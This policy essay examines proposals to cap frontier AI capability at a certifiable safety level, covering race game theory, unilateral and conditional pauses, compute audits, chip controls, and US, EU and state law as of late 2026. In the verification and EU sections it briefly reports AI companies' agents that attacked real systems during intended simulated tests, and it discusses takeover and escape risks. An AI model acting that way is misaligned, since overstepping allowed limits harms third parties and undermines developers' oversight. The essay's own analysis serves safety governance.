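In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. This commitment is weaker than a cap because it leaves the burden of proof on those who see danger. Under a cap, a developer stops when it can't demonstrate safety, even if its leaders are confident.

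Amodei's legislative plan is stricter than that promise. If safety failed to keep up with capability, the plan's rule on capability thresholds would itself produce a halt. His rejection of a pause therefore depends on a forecast that assurance will keep up.

Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including any regulator or standards body that might certify it. They want a halt until researchers have solved the critical problems, which could take decades, and they accept that this would mean giving up useful AI and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Because the halt would end once those problems were solved, it is also a cap with a demanding standard. They and Amodei disagree mostly about how soon the certifiable level of capability can rise and how much evidence should be required to raise it.

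Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in December, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate a slowdown. American companies would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. In August the group had been divided on whether to slow down aggressively straight away. All its members thought it would be right to do so once AI could do the work of a company's software engineers, but some saw little or no benefit in starting earlier.

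A pause still needs a procedure for ending it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting". International green-lighting is harder to arrange, because inspectors may need to see each country's algorithms and the arrangement could concentrate power. Governments could agree to halt first and decide later how to approve further development. But Carlsmith warns that if some developers evade the halt, the question of what to approve could quickly become urgent. A cap has to specify what can be approved from the start, which makes it harder to negotiate than a halt but easier to end.

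### The fear of stopping for too long

Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. Others fear that development would never resume. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of an extremely long stop is low and that overregulation matters very little compared with underregulation. Grace compares people with this fear to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as they believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. They also assume that people today can be trusted with the decision but later generations can't.

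wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives a reason why people might want to restart and still struggle to do so. On this account, AI progress depends on cheaper computing and rising investment, and most of the recent speed comes from investment. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Computing would keep getting cheaper, but progress would be much slower. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

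This is a plausible account of why progress would restart slowly, but weak evidence that it would stop permanently. If computing keeps getting cheaper, each later attempt needs less investment. Under a rule that stops only frontier training, companies can keep earning money from their existing models. A published standard for raising the limit would also give investors some idea of the conditions they were waiting for. A rule that withdrew today's models would damage funding far more.

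Even a temporary stop can be costly. At the present death rate of 0.75% a year, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during a 30-year halt:

1 − 0.9925<sup>30</sup> ≈ 20%

Suppose, very generously, that safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, and that a takeover would kill everyone. Counting only people alive today, a halt that removed most of the takeover risk would still be better than accepting a 40% chance of takeover, but much worse than accepting a 1% chance. Grace's ranking of the two mistakes is therefore convincing if the danger is close to the AI Futures Project's estimates, but much less convincing if Amodei is right that careful developers can make the danger very small.

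## Restraint by one developer and restraint conditional on others

A developer that believes in a cap still has to decide whether to keep to it when its rivals may not. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and examines why companies that would all prefer to slow down together might fail to do so.

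### A game with two developers

Suppose two equal developers each choose whether to hold to a cap or exceed it. If both make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one exceeds the cap, it earns 9 and the other earns 1. The chance of a disaster is 0 if both hold, 0.15 if one exceeds and 0.2 if both do, and a disaster costs each developer L. A developer's expected payoff is its earnings minus the chance of disaster times L. If L is 20, for example, a developer that exceeds the cap alone gets

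9 − 0.15 × 20 = 6

The table gives one developer's payoff in each situation.

| Cost of disaster, L | Both hold | It exceeds, rival holds | It holds, rival exceeds | Both exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| 40 | 5 | 3 | −5 | −3 |
| 100 | 5 | −6 | −14 | −15 |

If L is 20, each developer does better to exceed the cap whatever its rival does. Exceeding gives it 6 rather than 5 if the rival holds to the cap, and 1 rather than −2 if the rival exceeds it. Both developers therefore exceed the cap and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If L is between about 27 and 80, each developer does better to hold if the other holds, and to exceed if the other exceeds. If L is above 80, holding is better in both cases.

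A promise to hold is worth nothing when L is 20, because each developer would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word. When L is 40, a promise can be enough if the other side believes it. With q as the chance that the rival holds, a developer should hold if

q > 40/L − 0.5

At L = 40, the developer has to think the rival is more likely than not to hold. At L = 30 it has to be 83% sure, and at L = 60 only 17%. Information about what a rival is doing is therefore valuable in the middle case but doesn't affect the choice in the other two.

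Beliefs about risk matter just as much, because dividing both disaster probabilities by five has the same effect on the choice as cutting L from 100 to 20. So a developer that thinks disaster is five times less likely than its rival does will exceed the cap, even if both would lose the same amount. A cautious rival for which L is 40 should then exceed it too, though it would have stayed within the cap if the other developer were equally cautious. Convincing one sceptic of the danger can therefore do more to keep developers within the cap than a promise among those who already agree about the risk.

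A company's L also leaves out most of the harm, because that harm falls on other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this effect from impatience and the prize for winning, which are two other reasons to race. Companies could be in the first row of the table while the public would be in the last.

People who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence usually have the first row in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of competition between countries. It argues that racing increases the risks and makes the opponent more likely to race, and that supporters may overestimate the rewards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It suggests that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium, because an uncontrolled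 superintelligence could harm them more than a safe victory would benefit them.

### Models of a longer race

Developers choose how fast to go as well as whether to obey a rule. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely a disaster is. Adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can increase the danger. Letting teams know how capable each one is can also increase it, because a leader that sees a rival close behind can take few precautions without losing its lead.

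In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that if the same total resources are spread across more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them. Mergers could reduce the risk in some circumstances, though they would also concentrate power.

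The model closest to a cap at the certifiable level is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, while a safety threshold corresponding to A(t) rises steadily. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

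In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant rate, λ. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The game again has three cases:

- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is not stable and the companies race.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to the threshold are stable.
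- If λ > (1 − g)α, keeping to the threshold is stable and unconditional racing is not.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3. If safety advances at half of top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so the companies race. At 90% of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the companies can keep to the threshold. Faster safety research therefore raises the cap and makes companies more willing to respect it, because they give up less growth by doing so.

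The outcome in this model also depends on where the leader starts. When a leader stops at the threshold, its rival catches up, and both then advance only as fast as safety does. But a leader already far above the threshold keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A cap should therefore be easier to agree on before the frontier passes the certifiable level than afterwards.

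Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can see a rival's model only after a delay. In the middle range of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who studied information about who is ahead, whereas a company deciding whether to keep a conditional cap needs to know whether its rival is keeping it.

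Even that kind of information can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and each company suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If the companies have little trust in each other, they race until disaster. If they have moderate trust, they may stop at once, but detecting a rival's stop faster can initially undermine this, because each would rather wait and see the other stop first.

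A model of an AI race can assume that companies calculate their interests perfectly, but people don't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Participants' early choices, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe development, so appetite for risk alone could not explain it. The experiment is only loose evidence about AI companies, because each participant's risk fell on that participant alone, whereas an AI disaster would hit both developers. But it gives some reason to think that a false rumour of a rival's progress could start a race.

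### Should a careful company stop alone?

In autumn 2026, the writer Scott Alexander argued against unilateral pauses in his essay *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). By his definition, SURA's supporters believe that a company worried about AI should stop whether or not others do, that its worried employees should resign, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if its rivals don't.

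*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's view that a global pause, his "Plan A", would be best but probably won't happen. He argues that under "Plan C", which covers everything else, much of the hope of survival depends on careful companies being in the lead. If those companies stop and their worried staff resign, less careful developers will build the dangerous systems. Alexander's second choice, after a global pause, is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

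The two-developer game assumes that the risk is lower when one developer exceeds the cap (15%) than when both do (20%). Alexander in effect denies this when the company that drops out is the careful one. If having that company in the race kept the total risk at, say, 12%, its stopping alone would raise the risk to 15%, and no value of L could make that worthwhile. The disagreement is therefore about whether a careful competitor makes the race safer because it might win, or more dangerous because it speeds everyone up.

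The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander chose a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a company stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and resume if no other developer follows. The company would move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals.

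Such a trial could be cheap compared with its possible benefit. Suppose the L = 40 game repeats every month for a year, with all payoffs scaled down, and both developers start by exceeding the cap. One holds for a month and loses 2, because it gets −5 instead of −3. If the rival follows, both gain 8 in each of the remaining 11 months. The trial is worth making if the chance of that is above

2 ÷ (8 × 11) ≈ 2%

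If nobody follows and the company keeps losing 2 in every later month because it never regains its position, the chance has to be above about 22%. That threshold is much harder to meet, but far from impossible.

Irving also disputes the claim that a conditional pause is easier to achieve than a unilateral one. A company that promises to stop if others stop has to judge what others are doing and how they will react to its own choice. The evidence for these judgments is ambiguous, and companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence. A company can carry out a limited unilateral pause without settling these questions, although it has to face them when it decides whether to resume. Irving's plan therefore seems better suited to the middle case, where somebody has to move first and being wrong for a while would be tolerable.

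Other replies were more hostile to Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that it amounts to racing. As he describes the plan, the careful companies would widen their lead, pause together when AI was about to become dangerous, and release a safe system just before the others caught up. But every side tends to think it is the good one, and a rule of getting ahead is bad when all of them follow it. Plan C also has a practical weakness, because it needs companies to stop late, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader far above the safety threshold won't stop.

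Alexander answered that a country can want mutual disarmament without giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) changes the analogy so that firing more than 100 warheads would kill everyone, including the side that fired them. A country that joined the arms race to stop a hostile one would then deserve condemnation too. Which analogy fits better depends on whether a lead in AI protects whoever holds it. It would if the leader could use the extra time to make its system safe.

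Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause may well fail. He still expects reasonable kinds of unilateral stopping to help on balance, even under Plan C, though he admits it is unclear whether they would help or hurt.

#### Carlsmith's case for brakes

Carlsmith argues that if some realistic futures require people to slow AI down to survive, then refusing ever to do so means planning to die in those futures. This is an argument for "building the brakes" so that people can stop if stronger evidence of danger appears, and it doesn't require anyone to stop today. The narrow supply chain for chips gives governments some leverage, and Carlsmith expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

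Restraint could do harm, and Carlsmith worries most about restraint that concentrates power or unwisely cedes ground to authoritarian regimes. A badly designed slowdown could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, or let progress build up and then arrive all at once in a society that hasn't adapted. Carlsmith still favours trying hard to make restraint possible, and is more optimistic about rules within one country than about international ones. The risks of ceding ground are smaller for a short trial like Irving's than for an open-ended stop.

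### What developers have done

Some companies' safety policies include conditions about their rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small in that case. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

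Clauses like these follow the best strategy for L = 40, which is to hold while the rival holds and exceed once it exceeds. If the rival knows this, it has less to gain from going first. The weakness is that each company judges the other's conduct. Suppose two companies have such clauses and review each other four times a year, with a 10% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the other has broken the cap. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

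1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 57%

If two companies each restrain themselves only as long as the other does, one company's mistaken belief that the other has relaxed its safeguards could lead both to relax theirs. Requiring a company to make a public announcement and wait before relaxing its safeguards would give the other a chance to correct the mistake.

In November 2026, Anthropic also acted alone, delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of the post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number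 of researchers from capability work to safety.

Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by much less, only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The pause therefore seems to do more to improve security, and perhaps to show good faith, than to slow the race. If waiting barely slows Anthropic's research, its rivals also learn little about how much the company would give up.

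Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Amodei. The pause protects the public from misuse and costs the company sales. But if rivals can't see the models Anthropic uses internally, they may find it harder to tell whether it is keeping to a conditional cap. Regular reports on those models from outside evaluators would reduce that problem.

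### The race to the top

Amodei's broader case for taking such steps alone is the "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it works, and uses competition to make others copy it. He stresses that this does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

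Bengio and colleagues offer some outside support for the claim that practices spread. They report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence on how well these work over time. They also warn that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful ones. Amodei's own evidence comes from recruitment at a company with an interest in the conclusion, and it is more convincing for practices that require little sacrifice than for a cap that makes a company lose its lead.

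In the game with L = 20, exceeding the cap is worth 1 more to a company than holding if its rival holds, and 3 more if its rival exceeds it. A company that gained more than 3 in recruits, customers and reputation by holding would therefore hold whatever its rival did. A gain of 3 is a third of what a lone leader earns, which seems a lot to expect from goodwill. A fine of the same size for exceeding the cap would have the same effect.

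Critics of voluntary restraint prefer fines. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar David Karpf argues that the AI industry can't restrain itself, because its interests conflict with the moral concerns of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Banking supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf compares outside monitors without that backing to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also says that the regulations Anthropic supports all give it an advantage.

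This distrust is an obstacle even if Amodei is sincere. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. In the middle case of the game, a company that nobody trusts can't persuade its rivals to hold by promising that it will hold too.

Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works best when the responsible company is in front, but that staying in front speeds up the whole field. A binding cap would force that company to choose between keeping its lead and not speeding up the field, since it would have to stop and let others catch up.

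### Followers, distillation and theft

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that careful companies can accept monitoring and delays because they have a lead. If they paused, he says, those behind would catch up and competition would push companies into riskier strategies. Under the cap, a follower does no harm by catching up to the certifiable level, but the danger comes when it goes past that level.

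Followers can catch up faster by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and fine-tunes its own model on them. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this can bring a large gain for a small fraction of the original training cost.

The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between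 American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Vitalik has some sympathy for Chinese developers that publish their weights, and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously.

If followers depend partly on copying, a cap on the leaders will slow them too. Suppose capability is measured in months of the leader's normal progress, and each month a follower advances by

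0.4 + 0.1 × (its distance behind the leader)

In a simple model, a follower six months behind the leader makes one month's worth of progress each month, 0.4 from its own research and 0.6 from copying the leader, so it keeps pace. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it catches up, and takes about nine months to close the six-month gap. After that it has only its own research. Two years after the leader stopped, the follower has made about 12 months' worth of progress, instead of the 24 it would have made if the leader had continued.

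The numbers are invented, but they show how both sides of the argument can be right. The leader's cap halves the follower's progress over two years, but the follower still passes the cap after nine months. The cap would slow the follower less if most of its progress came from its own research, while a follower that relied almost entirely on copying might never get far beyond the leader.

A follower that steals the leader's weights closes the whole gap at once and needs no further access. A cap on release prevents distillation but not theft, so better security during a pause helps preserve the lead a company would need if its rivals refused to join. Security can't stop a follower from doing its own research, so a leader that wants its cap to outlast its head start eventually needs the follower to accept a limit too.

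## Verification and legal force

A leader that wants its followers to accept a limit needs a way to check whether they comply, and someone must be able to stop a developer that doesn't. Auditors, resident evaluators and chip designers could each supply part of the evidence, but few authorities have the power to act on it. As of December 2026, no American or European law requires developers to show that a model is safe before training it.

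### Three ways to check

Inspectors have to confirm that a company used its declared computing power as it says it did, and that it has no undeclared computing power in known or hidden data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) gives reasons to start with computing power: inspectors can measure it, and only a few companies have large amounts of it.

The cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean propose relies on an audit with three steps:

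1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the user, the model and whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes each category's share, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

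In their example, where capability research takes 64% of compute, another 7% is idle.

An auditor could tell from such figures whether a company had moved compute out of capability research as it promised, unless the company hid or mislabelled the work. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100 chips, reports 7% of them as idle, and secretly trains a model on those at 40% of full speed. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it could complete

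70,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

That is more than twice California's threshold. Electricity meters should expose a false claim that the chips were idle, because busy chips draw far more power. Meters would help less if the company had labelled the training as customer service. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals are too coarse to catch covert development, and that inspectors need tamper-resistant evidence about each job.

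Even accurate figures would not reveal a model far above the certifiable level that only the company's staff use.

Evaluators who work inside the company are more likely to notice such a model. In Amodei's plan, evaluators with an employee's access would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators on these terms.

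Evaluators with an employee's access could also hear what worries the staff. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. But these evaluators would also miss what employees miss. Anthropic's staff, for example, did not find the transcripts of a January break-in until August. Evaluators who find a breach can only report it, because they lack the legal backing that Karpf thinks monitors need.

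Controls built into chips could prevent a breach as well as reveal it. *How to not build AGI* lists several:

- A chip reports its location, and shuts down in places where the rules don't allow it.
- A chip connects only to others on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- A chip runs for a licensed number of operations and then stops until an authority renews the licence.
- The hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

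A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed would use up a licence for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days:

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10<sup>5</sup> × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 250,000 seconds

An authority could then stop a training run within days simply by not renewing the licence.

Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, are more cautious. They review eleven mechanisms and say some aren't ready to deploy, particularly those that modify hardware. They would also track chips through a global registry and require sellers to verify their customers' identities. Neither plan lets a chip measure capability, so a developer with a better algorithm could exceed the capability cap using a permitted amount of compute.

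| Breach | Compute-use audit | Embedded evaluators | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above a compute limit | Detects it if the logs are complete | Detect it if they learn of the run | Can prevent it |
| Training in a hidden data centre | Misses it | Probably miss it | Can prevent it if the chips need licences |
| Model above the certified level, used only by staff | Shows how much staff use it, but not what it can do | Have the best chance of detecting it | Miss it, unless the licence covers only approved models |
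| Permitted run that exceeds the cap through a better algorithm | Misses it | May detect it by testing the model | Miss it |

The methods work better together. An evaluator who can read the compute logs knows which unreleased models staff use most, and can test those first.

### What existing law can enforce

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Power over a model's capability |
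|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No set limit |
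| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No set limit |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, board oversight | None |

The EU has the strongest powers. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore keep a model it considers too dangerous off the European market, but it has no fixed capability level to enforce. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models set their own limits on acceptable risk.

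The Act is much weaker against a model that stays inside a company. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Whether the exemption covers the 2026 break-ins is in dispute. The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers argue such testing is beyond the law's reach. Both sides have a case, because the companies meant to run simulated tests but their agents attacked real systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If the exemption applies, a developer could train a model above any certifiable level and use it for its own research without breaking the Act.

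SB 53 covers internal use mainly by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also makes a company's published framework partly binding, because the state can fine a company that doesn't follow it. If the framework includes a cap, California can enforce it until the company changes it, which the company may do if it publishes the change and its reasons.

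New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 3%. Even the larger fine might not exceed the profit from breaking a cap that rivals keep. The audits in Illinois, which Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), should make broken promises easier to detect, but the Illinois law sets no capability level at which a company must stop. Amodei describes all three state laws as transparency legislation and says it is time for more binding rules.

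The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies entirely on the companies. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president and xAI's Elon Musk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it acknowledges that governments may eventually make the measures law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start". If all six companies carried it out, outsiders would know more about internal models, but no company would have to hold one back.

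### Blocking power in two Anthropic proposals

Anthropic has put forward two quite different versions of a government veto. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

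Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei went much further and asked that the government be able to block internal training and use, as well as releases, "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland). A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that this power, combined with Amodei's capability thresholds, comes close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could act even without an imminent danger.

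| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Required risk | Foreseeable, imminent and above a set size | Unacceptable to the public |
| Who decides | A federal court | The government, through an administrative process |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
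| Stronger state laws | Overridden on frontier safety | Allowed in most areas |

Only the November version could support a cap at the certifiable level. A cap requires the developer to demonstrate safety, but the draft requires the government to prove danger. A model with a 1% monthly chance of causing a takeover would fail almost any safety standard, but the Commerce Department might struggle to persuade a judge that the harm was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of the bill, notes that it doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

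Hashim also compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the act's duties, which increase with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reports. Hashim considers the act stronger because it sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them compete to offer the least demanding audit. Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

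The company defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It later called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Amodei's November essay says any federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, a position Mowshowitz strongly supports. The essay is a set of principles, so the revised bill will be better evidence of what the company wants.

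#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models businesses use. He is right that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs more easily. A $20 million assessment would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, but 0.04% for one earning $50 billion.

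One reply is to exempt small developers, as New York does with its revenue threshold. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and modify. The two replies conflict, because exempting small companies would also exempt some of the models that worry the advocates. Requirements based on what a model can do would suit a cap better, with public funding for assessments that small companies can't afford.

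The October draft is the better evidence of capture, because it would have benefited Anthropic by making its models harder to block. A strict veto would bind Anthropic as much as its rivals. It could still favour large companies if they helped write the standards, which is a good reason to have an agency set them and license the evaluators.

### Rules that cross borders

In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among the signatories and stresses that the letter asks for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Those means include ways to verify that others have slowed down too. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the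 letter.

The White House has since decided to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step that Amodei welcomes in a footnote to the November essay. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't let either country inspect the other's data centres or learn about a model that has caused no incident.

The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed Burnham's call. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the talks would include the governments that matter. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and the compact as announced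 includes no capability limit.

Export controls already have legal force, though they serve a different purpose from a capability cap. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. Such controls can slow a follower without its consent, but they leave it free to build the most dangerous model its remaining chips allow. They may also make China less willing to accept a shared limit, since Chinese officials could see the limit as another way to keep their companies behind. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement. He also backs three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act. As first introduced,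 that bill would have required location verification on exported chips, which could later help inspectors find hidden data centres.

### What would have to change

American law needs the most urgent change because it governs the companies with the strongest models. An agency would need the power to block training, internal use and release whenever a developer can't meet the safety standard. Amodei's plan provides most of this if the agency places the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits that rise only as companies prove their safeguards, but Parekh notes that they don't say who would enforce them. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but any bill still needs the signature of the president, who has told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

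California could act sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so a state law that turned the frameworks developers write for themselves under SB 53 into fixed limits would bind most of the leading American developers. The dispute over federal override of state AI laws is therefore especially important for a cap. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that any override should be "surgical", but even one limited to frontier safety would block such a state law.

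The EU would have to extend its AI Act to models that companies use only internally. The Act would then cover such models at developers working in Europe, but the Commission would have little power over an American company's internal research beyond threatening to exclude its products from the EU market.

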